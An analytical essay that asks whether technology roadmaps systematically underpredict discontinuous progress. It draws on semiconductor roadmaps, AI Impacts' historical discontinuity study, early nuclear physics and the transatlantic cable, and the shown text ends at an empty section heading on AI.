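# Do Roadmap-Based Forecasts Underpredict Discontinuous Progress in AI?

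## Roadmaps, trend lines, and what counts as a discontinuity

Technology forecasting estimates when a technical capability will arrive, or how good it will be by a given date. Companies use it to plan factories and research, and people who worry about dangerous AI use it to judge how long they have to prepare. One long-established method starts from a technology roadmap, a document that lists dated technical goals and the engineering steps, known or still missing, that lead to them. Roadmaps have both overestimated and underestimated progress. The chip industry's joint *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, listed processors running at 28.75 gigahertz for 2016, but nobody has ever sold one. *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025), from the US military's research agency, DARPA, planned three years of work on AI for mathematics, with the Riemann hypothesis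 (a famous conjecture about prime numbers) as a test field. In the first of those years, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with the AI model Claude, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

Arguments about AI risk often rely on missed forecasts like the mathematical one. Many people consider a capability unlikely until someone can describe how to build it, a rule referred to here as the visible-path requirement. If forecasts that follow this rule regularly predict capabilities later than they arrive, people who wait for a visible path will also be late with their safeguards. Whether this happens regularly is an empirical question that two conflicting anecdotes cannot settle.

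### Three ways to forecast

A roadmap-based forecast lists the engineering steps needed to reach a capability, estimates how long each will take, and uses those estimates to predict when the capability will arrive. If a new chip needs a better light source, which is expected to take four years, and then a new insulating material, which is expected to take three, the forecast is seven years from now. The 2001 ITRS used this method on a large scale, with 839 experts in twelve working groups filling in tables of requirements up to fifteen years ahead.

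Unlike a roadmap, trend extrapolation ignores the intermediate steps. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, describe it as finding the curve that best fits past measurements and extending that curve into the future. For example, a quantity that has doubled every two years should quadruple in the next four. Tsai and colleagues note that success depends on picking a suitable curve. If Anyone Builds It's *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* raises a deeper objection. Steady lines on graphs often continue for another year or two, but people usually want to know which level on the graph matters in the world. For example, a test score doesn't show when a model will be able to run a laboratory.

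A compute-based forecast sets in advance the level a trend must reach. It estimates the computing power a capability needs and projects when the available computing power will reach that amount. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the growth of processing power with an estimate for the human brain and forecast human-level AI by 2010. According to *Moore's Law*, an entry in a wiki about the blog Astral Codex Ten, the processing power was available in 2008, nearly on schedule. Human-level AI had still not been achieved in 2010. The method therefore avoids the complaint about trend lines only by relying on an estimate of what the capability requires, which may be harder to know than the growth of computing power.

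Real documents mix these methods, so it is hard to blame a missed forecast on any one of them. The ITRS started from Moore's law (in its version, the number of components on a chip doubles every 18 months) and described what the industry would have to develop to keep up that pace. Much of the target therefore came from a trend line, and engineers supplied the steps to reach it or noted that they had none.

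### Measuring a jump

A discontinuity is a sudden gain on a measured quantity, sized by the years the earlier trend would have needed for it. The research group AI Impacts built a large historical study on this measure, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), and the calculation comes down to one line:

size in years = (new value − value the old trend predicted for that date) ÷ old yearly gain

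In an invented example, the best shirt-folding machine folds 32 shirts an hour in 2018 and 40 in 2020, a gain of 4 a year. A new machine folds 100 in 2023, when the old trend would have reached 52. The gap of 48 shirts, divided by 4 a year, is a discontinuity of 12 years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gets the same figure by converting the gain of 60 shirts since 2020 into 15 years of progress at the old rate, then subtracting the 3 years that passed. Because of this subtraction, a field that stalls for a century and then makes up all the lost ground at once scores zero.

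AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred. Measured against a straight line, the shirt machine is a 12-year jump, which just counts as substantial. If the growth from 32 to 40 was instead exponential, at about 12 percent a year, the trend predicts roughly 56 shirts for 2023 and would take a bit over five more years to reach 100, so the jump falls short of substantial. AI Impacts had researchers choose the curve by judgement, leaning towards exponential when the data were ambiguous. It reserved the word "robust" for jumps that clearly leave a well-established trend, which two data points are too few to provide.

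Measuring a jump in years of progress at the previous rate works poorly for the first appearance of something. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts points out that when a count goes from zero to one, the previous rate was zero, so the jump equals infinitely many years of progress. This is true of the first unit of any brand of scooter, so the group sets such cases aside. The same problem arises with a proof of a particular conjecture, which either exists or doesn't. Testing whether AI progress in mathematics jumped requires a graded measure, such as the share of a fixed list of open problems that AI systems can solve.

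The other is a change of pace. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined how well OpenAI's models predict unseen text before any further training. The error measure, called loss, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This could happen without a large jump by any single model. Yet after one full year at the new pace, the loss would be about six years ahead of the old trend, and it would be ten years ahead well before the end of the second year. Under AI Impacts' rules, a researcher would by then probably have recognised a new, faster trend and started measuring from that, so the change might never be counted as a discontinuity, even though plans based on the old trend would be badly wrong.

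A claim that AI progress has jumped also doesn't mean much unless it names the quantity. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has pointed out that OpenAI's loss data depart from their trend while two broad indexes of model capability, ECI and MCI, do not. Its researchers hypothesise that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

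### Surprise without a jump, and a jump without surprise

A surprise is an outcome outside the range forecasters gave, while a discontinuity depends only on the measurements, so either can occur without the other.

Language models are the standard example of surprise on a smooth trend. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) reports that as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), overall loss falls along a curve so regular that they can calculate it beforehand. Particular skills don't improve as regularly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time, while the 13-billion version got 8 percent right and the 175-billion version got 80 percent right. The paper compares this to weather, where the average for a season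 is easier to predict than any one day.

Some of that abruptness comes from having few points to plot. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) argues that with only five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a smooth but steep S-shaped curve will look like a sudden jump. The paper plots many more models on four tasks that earlier researchers had called "emergent", meaning that the skill seemed to appear suddenly, and finds smooth curves. It also often forecasts where performance will take off, using only models that scored slightly better than guessing.

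That is good evidence against a sudden jump, at least on those tasks, but weaker evidence that anyone will see the next skill coming, because the researchers already knew which four tasks to plot. Ganguli and colleagues stress that people may not discover whole areas of a model's competence until someone happens to try the right input. Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend for a skill that nobody has measured.

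The intercontinental missile is the opposite case, a break that people could have foreseen. AI Impacts measured how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic. The record was 288 knots in 1945, and in 1957 a Soviet rocket, the R-7, raised it to about 10,000 knots, a jump equal to around 500 years of progress at the earlier rate. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it needs a very high launch speed to cross an ocean. Someone who understood this and followed the growing range of rockets had a fair chance of predicting the jump, even though it could not be predicted from the trend in speed alone.

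Preparedness depends on having enough lead time to put a safeguard in place before the capability it guards against arrives. The forum post *More on disambiguating "discontinuity"* distinguishes a break from the earlier curve, a steep curve, and a short time on the calendar. It notes that a jump might at least serve as an alarm, though perhaps too late, while slow and steady progress might let people get used to each change and miss the danger. Even a smooth trend can leave too little lead time if nobody is tracking it.

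### Errors that lean one way

The signed error, which is the forecast date minus the actual date, shows whether a forecast was too late or too early. A positive error means the capability arrived earlier than forecast. For example, a forecast of 2030 for something that arrives in 2026 has a signed error of plus four years. Moravec's 1988 prediction has an error of about plus two years for processing power and a negative error for human-level AI, which had not arrived by the forecast date of 2010.

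Some outcomes have no exact signed error. The 28.75-gigahertz processor has not arrived, so its error is at least ten years on the negative side and grows each year. A capability that no roadmap listed has no forecast date, so it has no signed error and drops out of any average. Excluding these capabilities makes roadmaps look more accurate than they are. If roadmaps fail mainly by leaving things out, the errors on what they included will not show it, so omissions need to be counted separately.

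"Systematic" means that errors lean one way across many cases. A method that is always two years late is biased but fairly accurate, while one with errors of plus eight and minus eight years is unbiased but poor. A list of famous misses can't show bias by itself, because people remember the expert who called something impossible shortly before it happened and forget the larger number of experts who were right about things that never came. AI Impacts acknowledges a similar problem in its own collection. It looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it offers its counts only as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are.

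A discontinuity is by definition a departure from the extrapolated trend, so trend extrapolation underpredicts every discontinuity by exactly the size of the jump. Choosing cases because progress came faster than expected will therefore make nearly any forecasting method look slow. Researchers can test whether roadmaps did worse than a rival method on the same jumps, and whether the rival's advantage came with more false alarms elsewhere.

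### Targets are not forecasts

A target is a date or value that a plan sets as a goal, and it need not be anyone's best guess. The distinction matters when scoring a roadmap. The ITRS describes its figures as "targets" in one place and as "current best estimates" of timing in another. Its coordinating committee set the top-level numbers partly to counter the working groups' tendency to become conservative about their own detailed requirements, so some of the ambition in the tables was deliberate. That tendency is also a small piece of evidence from inside the industry that engineers who reason step by step may underpredict progress.

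The ITRS marks an entry red when the industry knows no manufacturable solution, and it admits that red covers two different opinions. Sometimes the experts think the industry will reach the value, perhaps late, by some means they can't yet name, and sometimes they think it never will. Treating every number as "on the road to sure implementation", the ITRS warns, "would be a serious mistake". Scoring a red entry as a forecast is reasonable, with an allowance for lateness, if the experts expected the industry to reach the value, but it reverses their opinion if they thought the industry never would.

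DARPA's mathematics plan sets targets for its contractors but gives no date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it cannot have got that date wrong. However, DARPA asked bidders for evidence that their approach could reach the targets, which implies that somebody thought them hard but achievable within a three-year programme. A target is therefore rough evidence of what the people who set it considered ambitious, but it is a forecast only if they also said how likely it was to be met.

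Evidence that could settle the question has to meet three conditions. Someone must have written the prediction down before the event, with a date or a value and preferably a range. Someone else must be able to check what happened. A rival method must also have predicted the same quantity, at the same time and from the same information, because a five-year error is hard to judge without knowing whether the trend line missed by one year or twenty. Historical cases rarely meet this last condition. Tsai and colleagues, who screened 5,498 articles on technology forecasting and kept 25 that met their criteria, write that no method is yet generally accepted as superior, and that the choice depends on the available data and experts, the field, and what the users need.

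## Why asking for a visible path could bias a forecast, and in which direction

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke argued in *Profiles of the Future* (1962) that experts call things impossible too readily, in a chapter that Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints in abridged form. He described two mistakes. In a failure of nerve, the facts that show something is possible are already available, but the critic won't accept where they lead. The astronomer Simon Newcomb made this mistake when he "proved" that flight was impossible after the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In a failure of imagination, the critic reasons correctly from every known fact but doesn't allow for a decisive one that nobody has discovered yet. The philosopher Auguste Comte made this mistake in 1835 when he wrote that astronomers could never learn the chemistry of the stars. Within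 fifty years of his death, they had done so with the spectroscope, which identifies a material's composition from its light.

Only the failure of imagination counts against requiring a visible path. Newcomb had a path in front of him, so the requirement would have helped him. Comte met the requirement and was still wrong, because nobody in 1835 could have described a spectroscope, and the facts he had gave no way to learn what stars are made of. Clarke concluded that nobody can foresee a particular breakthrough, but that a picture of the future with no breakthroughs in it can't be right. If so, leaving them out biases every estimate towards too little progress, too late.

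Clarke also thought that too much imagination is much rarer than too little. He gave no count, and the dreamers he named, such as Roger Bacon with his flying machines, were mostly people whose ideas later came true, since such chapters leave out those whose machines never worked.

### The view from two years away

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied a similar argument to AI in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), a response to people who wanted to postpone safety work until artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) was clearly close. He argued that when experts say it is decades away, they are mostly reporting that they don't see how to build it, and that not seeing how feels the same two years before a breakthrough as it does fifty years before.

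Yudkowsky gave two reasons why not seeing a path is weak evidence that the path is long. First, progress depends on the people who know most, so someone with average knowledge can't tell whether the leading project has already found a way. Second, tools improve, and a researcher who judges the distance by the difficulty of this year's work ignores that improvement. In 2017 he guessed that one graduate student could do in a week whatever the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

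Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One said that accuracy on Winograd schemas, puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, would not rise from 50 or 60 percent to 80 or 90. A few months later a new method reached about 70 percent. The prediction still held when Yudkowsky wrote, but by a smaller margin than the researcher probably expected.

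The argument doesn't show that experts' forecasts are usually too late. If "fifty years" gives a listener no information about the date, it can be wrong in either direction, and Yudkowsky grants that people also said it when the event really was fifty years off. A reader's comment on the essay compares this to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The roller should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1. In the same way, a forecaster who faces a steady 5 percent yearly chance and says "twenty years" every year is right on average. In the last year before the event, that forecast is 19 years too late, so a list of famous misses would make even a perfect forecaster seem to predict events too late.

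### What Rutherford, Fermi and Wright said

Clarke and Yudkowsky both use the example of Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933 he said that anyone who looked to atoms for power was talking "moonshine". In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

The wording of Rutherford's remark varies. *Nature* reported it without conditions. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, quote a version limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and the knowledge of the day. The physicist Leo Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) includes a third version, quoted by its editors from a biography, in which Rutherford thought commercial use would probably never come.

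Rutherford's remark was correct with its conditions included. Two of his colleagues had split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only one proton in a hundred million split an atom. Even at 20,000 volts, the lowest voltage Rutherford mentioned in his later explanation, the machine would have used more than 100,000 times the energy it got back. Europhysics News (2011) also judges the remark true of a single reaction, and says it took a chain reaction to change the outlook for atomic power. Rutherford's answer concerned the equipment of 1933, but the *New York Herald Tribune* ran it under a headline calling an atom-powered world absurd.

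Historians also disagree about whether Rutherford meant it. According to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), the historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release the energy and deliberately played it down to postpone a terrible weapon. Around 1930 Rutherford did suggest to the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence, which fits Jenkin's account, though Badash and colleagues can't tell whether this was more than chatter. But in 1919, before anyone had found the neutron, he told an old friend in private that he slept soundly, because a feasible atomic explosion would have happened long ago on so old a planet. And in January 1936 he told a lecture audience that slow neutrons opened "new possibilities", if someone could find a cheap way to produce them in quantity. He probably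 wouldn't have said that in public if he was trying to hide the possibility. It seems likelier that he sincerely doubted the known methods but made an exception for neutrons, which puts his view closer to a red cell in a chip roadmap than to a flat denial.

Szilard read about the moonshine remark in a newspaper and, thinking it over as he crossed a London street, realised that an element that absorbed one neutron and emitted two could keep a reaction going. He applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would do it. He couldn't raise the £2,000 he wanted to test all 92. His favourite candidate, beryllium, failed, and so did indium. On 21 December 1938 Szilard, who had the best description of the path, wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin found the missing piece when they discovered that neutrons split uranium. *On the belated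 discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) describes this discovery as totally unexpected.

Yudkowsky also reports that Fermi was 90 percent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. The figure comes from Szilard, who recalled the conversation on tape about twenty years later. Fermi called it a "remote possibility" that splitting uranium released the neutrons a chain reaction needs, and put the chance at 10 percent when the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him. Something with a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so this outcome can't show that Fermi forecast badly. He had thought of the possibility independently of Szilard, ran his own experiment, and changed his position once the neutrons appeared in March 1939. Yudkowsky believes that Fermi later said nuclear power was fifty years away, but admits he has lost the citation.

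Rabi replied that 10 percent isn't remote "if it means that we may die of it". His objection was about what to do with a 10 percent chance, and it would have been just as valid if the uranium had turned out to release no neutrons.

Niels Bohr made a clearer error that spring. He could see the path to a bomb, which required separating a rare form of uranium, but he underestimated how feasible that step was. He thought it would take "the entire efforts of a country". A year later, two physicists in Birmingham calculated that a few kilograms would be enough, where people had assumed tons.

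The flight story is the least well documented. In Yudkowsky's version, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew, which would be a signed error of plus 48 years. The number comes from a speech Wilbur gave in Paris in 1908, quoted in Great Aviation Quotes, in which he made fun of his own predictions. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission gives his prediction as "not within our lifetime" and adds that Orville remembered it as a thousand years. Mississippi State University's page on the brothers remarks that such phrases grow over time. In all the versions, Wilbur was discouraged after a season of gliding and about to redo the calculations of lift and drag. He was working on the leading project, so his pessimism is a better example of judging how far away a goal is by the current difficulty than of lacking a visible path to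 it.

### Plans that promise too much

People who do have a list of steps tend to make the opposite mistake. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to expect their own project to go roughly as planned, even when they know that similar projects ran late. Someone forecasting from a roadmap can make this mistake by overestimating the chance that each step will succeed. These errors compound because every step has to work. Four independent steps that are each 80 percent likely to succeed have a 41 percent chance of all succeeding, but a planner who rates each at 95 percent would estimate 81 percent.

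Clarke's chapter contains a good example, though he used it to praise imagination. Charles Babbage had worked out the principles of automatic computing by 1819. He spent £17,000 of government money and much of his own fortune on his engines, but nobody could yet make gears precise enough for them. An editor's note at Fabius Maximus adds that London's Science Museum now has a working version of his simpler calculator, and that he never completed the design of the programmable machine. Computers arrived in the 1940s, and they were electronic. Babbage had been about a century too optimistic about the steps in his plan, and the plan didn't include the electronic route that worked.

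### Both errors in one sum

An invented example shows how the two errors combine. A capability can arrive by a listed path of four steps, each 80 percent likely to succeed within ten years, or by some route that nobody has listed, which has a 5 percent chance of turning up in any given year. The listed path has a chance of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent. The chance that no unlisted route turns up in ten years is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, about 60 percent, which leaves 40 percent for the unlisted routes. If the two are independent:

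chance within ten years = 1 − (1 − 0.41) × (1 − 0.40) = 65 percent

Different forecasters looking at the same world would give these answers:

| What the forecaster assumes | Stated chance | Compared with 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 80% likely each, no other routes | 41% | too low |
| Steps 90% likely each, no other routes | 66% | about right |
| Steps 95% likely each, no other routes | 81% | too high |
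| Every listed step certain | 100% | too high |
| Steps 80% likely each, other routes 15% a year | 88% | too high |

If a roadmap puts the chance of success too low, its forecast date will be too late, which is a positive signed error. Leaving out possible routes lowers the estimated chance and overrating the listed steps raises it, so the direction of the error depends on which mistake is larger. The planner who rates each step at 90 percent gets nearly the right answer because the two mistakes cancel, so checking the final number would not reveal either one.

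Leaving out the unlisted routes lowers the forecast by their chance of success multiplied by the chance that the listed path fails, here 0.40 × 0.59, or 24 points. The error is small when the listed path is nearly sure to work and largest when there is no listed path. A strict visible-path forecaster then says close to zero when the right answer is 40 percent, and this is the case where a sceptic feels safest applying the rule. The time span also matters, because the same unlisted routes have only about a 10 percent chance of succeeding over two years, but 79 percent over thirty.

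The 65 percent figure assumes that the routes succeed or fail independently. If every route depends on the same scarce researchers or faces the same hidden difficulty, the listed and unlisted routes will tend to fail together, and the true figure falls towards 41 percent. If the unlisted routes tend to succeed when the listed path fails, perhaps because people look for alternatives, the figure could be as high as 81 percent.

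### Setting the unlisted term

Forecasters have good reason to require a visible path, because without that requirement they could not rule out any claim. Atomic power supports the requirement, although it is usually cited against it. In 1900 the chemist Henry Carrington Bolton wondered whether discs of radium would soon light bicycles, and by 1903 the press was claiming that an ounce of radium could drive a car around the earth. The energy was real, but nobody could release it on demand. Someone who believed the newspapers in 1903 would have expected nuclear energy 39 years too early.

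Szilard turned out to be right about the chain reaction, but most of his proposals for producing one didn't work. Before he tried beryllium and indium, he proposed a chain reaction using alpha particles and protons to Rutherford, and later told a friend that he was thrown out of the office. Rutherford was right about that scheme, and so were the physicists who were unenthusiastic about beryllium. A rule that rejected each of Szilard's ideas until he could name a working element would have been right about those three and wrong about uranium for a few weeks. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells Rabi's reply to Fermi and also doesn't draw a general lesson about every remote possibility.

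The defence is right that a forecaster shouldn't believe a particular unexplained claim, but that doesn't make the combined chance of all the unexplained routes zero. Most lottery tickets lose, yet someone wins most weeks. The sensible way to set the unlisted term is to use a base rate, the frequency with which such things have happened in comparable cases. Suppose researchers listed every route that experts could describe to thirty technical goals, and ten years later found that twelve of the goals had been reached by some other route. The base rate would be 40 percent per decade, or about 5 percent a year.

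Setting the probability this way also limits enthusiasts. Anyone who gives each of 200 proposed breakthroughs a 5 percent chance per year is predicting about ten breakthroughs a year, which others can check against the actual count. The probability has to be set before the exciting claim appears, and it has to apply to the dull and silly claims in the same class.

Good base rates for unlisted routes are hard to get. Historical counts of jumps, such as AI Impacts', are a starting point, but they can include jumps that came by listed routes and miss unlisted routes that didn't produce a jump. The choice of rate also matters, since in the invented example raising it from 1 to 10 percent a year raises the total from 47 to 79 percent. If Yudkowsky is right about how fast tools improve in machine learning, a rate taken from older technologies will be too low for AI.

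### What the cases should show

If omitting routes is the larger error, forecasts built on listed steps should underpredict progress, especially at long range and where the path looked weakest, and capabilities that no roadmap mentioned should keep appearing. If optimism about the listed steps is the larger error, entries with dates should arrive late or never, and those that depend on many steps in a row should slip most. A single roadmap can make both errors.

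The direction of the bias should also depend on the field. Roadmaps should tend to give dates that are too early when a goal needs a long series of physical steps that all have to work, as in a chip factory, and too late when many people can cheaply try many routes, as in software or mathematics.

The best way to test whether roadmaps forecast advances too late because they miss routes is to compare them with trend lines. A trend line already reflects past advances that nobody listed beforehand, because those advances contributed to the measurements. Extending it should therefore be more accurate than a roadmap in cases where missing routes caused the error. If trend lines were just as late on the same cases, missing routes can't be the only reason the roadmaps were late.

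## How often technologies have jumped: the AI Impacts study

Nobody seems to have counted how often technologies succeeded by a route that no expert had listed. The closest substitute is a count of sudden jumps in past technologies, which Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo made at AI Impacts, mostly between 2015 and 2020. They wanted to estimate how likely such a jump was in AI. Their list mixes planned and unplanned jumps, so it can help judge roadmaps only after someone checks whether each jump was planned.

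### How the researchers looked for jumps

The group collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends, and offering between $50 and $500 for strong examples, as Discover reported. For each suggestion it took up, it looked for a quantity with historical data. It dropped or postponed about fifty suggestions, often because it couldn't find such data. It also excluded quantities that were bound to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street from one shop.

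For each data point, a researcher chose a linear or exponential trend and calculated average growth between the first and last points of the period that seemed relevant. The researchers kept the old trend after one jump and switched to a faster one only after two fast points in a row. One burst of progress can therefore be counted as two jumps.

The choice of curve can matter more than the data. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts lacked a full record of the largest ships, so it used the Royal Navy's biggest warships as a stand-in. Extending their growth in the usual way puts the *Great Eastern* about 400 years ahead. But the warships' growth fits a hyperbola better, and this curve, which reaches infinity in the late 1860s, puts the ship only 11 to 13 years ahead. Few forecasters would have trusted a curve that predicted infinitely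 large ships within about a decade, and rightly, since by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

### Ten events, or 88 jumps

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that each put some quantity more than a century ahead of a clear earlier trend. Five more events put a quantity between ten and a hundred years ahead. Another 48 events broke a trend by at least ten years, but those trends were too noisy, short or patchy for the break to be remarkable. The post gives the number of trends studied as 37 at the start and 38 in its summary, and AI Impacts uses 38 elsewhere.

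AI Impacts also publishes a much higher count of 88 discontinuities, 39 of them worth over a century of progress. The two counts agree because the 10, 5 and 48 events add up to 63, and AI Impacts attributes its 88 discontinuities to 63 events, counting an event once for every trend it breaks. Of the 88, 20 are robust, and 14 of those are worth over a century. These 14 come from the ten large events. The Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt broke three overlapping height records, the *Great Eastern* broke two ship size records, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic broke two speed records, and the other seven events broke one record each. The five smaller events account for the remaining six discontinuities, because the warship HMS *Warrior* broke two size records.

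The ten events are a better count of past technological jumps than the 88 discontinuities, which count one pyramid three times and include 68 breaks from trends that nobody could have extended with much confidence. Grace admits that much of the data is unreliable, but would be surprised if corrections changed the robust list by more than three entries.

### The transatlantic cable of 1858

Until 1858, ships were the fastest way to get a message from London to New York. IEEE Spectrum's *Crossing the Atlantic* gives 15 days and 12 hours for the steamship *Great Western* in 1838, and 8 days and 23 hours for the *Europa* by 1848. Over roughly 3,000 nautical miles, those times work out to 8 and 14 knots, a gain of about 0.59 knots a year.

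In August 1858 a project led by Cyrus Field completed a telegraph cable between Ireland and Newfoundland. *When Information Flows Became Fast* (Conversable Economist, 2018) reports that Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send, partly because the signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. At about six words an hour, AI Impacts' standard message of 140 characters, or about 25 words, would have taken around four hours. A ship would have had to travel at about 735 knots to deliver it as quickly.

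On a straight line, the ships would have reached about 20 knots by 1858, so:

size of the jump = (735 − 20) ÷ 0.59 ≈ 1,200 years

If the ships' speed grew by a constant percentage instead, the two crossings imply growth of 5.6 percent a year. At that rate, speed would reach 735 knots about 72 years after 1848, so the jump shrinks to about 62 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a longer list of crossings and puts the jump at 2,085 years. No steamship would ever have reached 735 knots, so these figures only measure the size of the gap.

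The result also depends on the length of the message. Grace calculates that anything over about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also stopped working after about 400 messages, when an engineer raised the voltage to strengthen the signal and ruined the insulation.

Field's team laid a lasting cable in 1866. The Atlantic Cable website's *Cable Signalling Speed and Traffic Capacity* lists it at six to eight words a minute, compared with a few words an hour for the first cable. AI Impacts counts this as a second jump, of 1,335 years. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, points out that anyone forecasting it at the time would have asked how soon someone could get a normal cable working and who would pay for the next expedition, rather than extrapolating from past message speeds. The 1866 cable performed about as well as a typical good cable of its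 day, so people who knew about telegraphs had little reason to be surprised by its speed.

Those people could still get the date wrong. Field began the project thirteen years before the 1866 success, according to American Heritage's *time machine 65*, and his expeditions tried to lay a cable in 1857, twice in 1858, and in 1865 and 1866. If the 1857 attempt counts as a forecast that a cable would work that year, it was one year too early for the cable that failed and nine years too early for the one that lasted. Both errors are much smaller than the trend line's, which was centuries too late. Much of the delay came from investors, who lost confidence after 1858.

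Anyone who needed to prepare for fast messages had eight years of warning between the two cables. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) suggests that this is common. The first version of a technology almost always has little practical value, and the technology then improves very quickly. Korzekwa hasn't rigorously checked how widely the pattern holds.

### Which of the ten had a plan?

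The events below are sorted by whether engineers had a stated plan, meaning a goal and a way of reaching it set out beforehand. AI Impacts didn't sort them this way. The sorting is a judgement based on each event's history, and several entries are debatable.

| Event | Years ahead of trend | Stated plan beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | over 1,000 | Unknown |
| *Great Eastern* | about 400 | Yes |
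| First Atlantic cable, 1858 | 2,085 | Yes |
| Second Atlantic cable, 1866 | 1,335 | Yes |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | 227 | Probably, in secret |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | 351 | Yes |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | over 100 | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | about 7,000 | Only after 1938, in secret |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | about 500 | Yes, mostly in secret |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | 140 | No |

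For the flight, the answer is a doubtful yes. The *Daily Mail* had offered a large prize before the First World War, which set a target without listing any steps. However, the main missing step was obvious, since a plane needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Aircraft speeds had been rising for years without affecting the Atlantic record, and all of that progress counted at once when planes could fly far enough.

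The bridge had a detailed design, but it relied on an unconfirmed theory that a long deck's own weight would steady it without the usual stiffening trusses. A strict sceptic could have denied that this was a known path. The Paris Gun, which shelled Paris from 75 miles away, must also have had a design, but its record was for altitude, which its builders wanted only to extend its range. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building.

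Nobody had a workable plan for nuclear weapons before the discovery of fission, but a few years later the Manhattan Project had a very good one. A reader's comment under *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* contrasts the bomb with steam engines, which people sold from 1698, more than a century before anyone worked out the theory of their efficiency. The bomb's engineers did the calculations first, and their device worked on the first try.

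The superconductor is the only case that clearly had no visible path. Superconductors conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature, and physicists took a 1957 theory to rule this out above about 30 kelvin. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller started testing copper oxides in 1983, on a hunch about how electrons would behave in them, and in 1986 found one that worked at around 30 kelvin. The next year, a related material worked above 90 kelvin. Someone who applied the visible-path requirement in 1985 would have given a 90-kelvin superconductor almost no chance.

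At most two of the ten events, or three if Djoser's builders were improvising, look like jumps that a forecaster reading engineers' plans would have missed because no path to them was known. Extrapolating the trend missed all ten, because the study selected events that departed from it. For these events, looking at what engineers were trying to build worked better than extrapolating past progress.

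That is weaker support for roadmaps than it appears. The list is mostly large constructed things, such as bridges and giant ships, which nobody can build without a plan, so nearly all of them were bound to have had one. A list of drugs or materials would probably contain more surprises like the superconductor. The ten are also all successes, and a fair test would include plans that failed, which AI Impacts had no reason to collect. The three military plans were wholly or mostly secret, so a forecaster who waited to see a path to the atomic bomb would have found little to read after about 1940, just when the path was becoming clear to the people working on it.

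### A more random sample

In the AI Impacts study, 12 of the 38 trends (32 percent) had at least one robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance per year of such a jump. These jumps contributed about 14 percent of all the progress in the study. Because of how AI Impacts picked its trends, its rates are only upper bounds.

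In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selection bias by taking 50 technologies, from aviation to roller coasters, from a Wikipedia list of histories. Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have, and 18 probably didn't. Twelve of the 50, or 24 percent, had a big jump. Sempere guessed that about a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or roughly 10 percent. In the comments, a member of the AI Impacts project compared the two lists and found that three of seven supposedly big jumps had passed that test, which would give about the same answer.

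This sample is less selected but more loosely measured, because Sempere mostly judged each technology from its Wikipedia entry. For example, Sempere listed the transistor as a possible big jump because of the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible. But a reply under the *gradualism* conversation cites data showing that computations per dollar improved at practically the same rate before and after the MOSFET's invention in 1959.

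The yearly rate is also uncertain because it depends on the counting method. Sempere's overall figure is 0.1 percent a year, like AI Impacts'. But among technologies that do jump, the average wait is 1,055 years if counting starts when a technology is first mentioned, and 88 years if counting starts no earlier than 1750 and printing is left out. The second method makes the yearly chance of a jump about ten times higher for these technologies.

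### What carries over to AI

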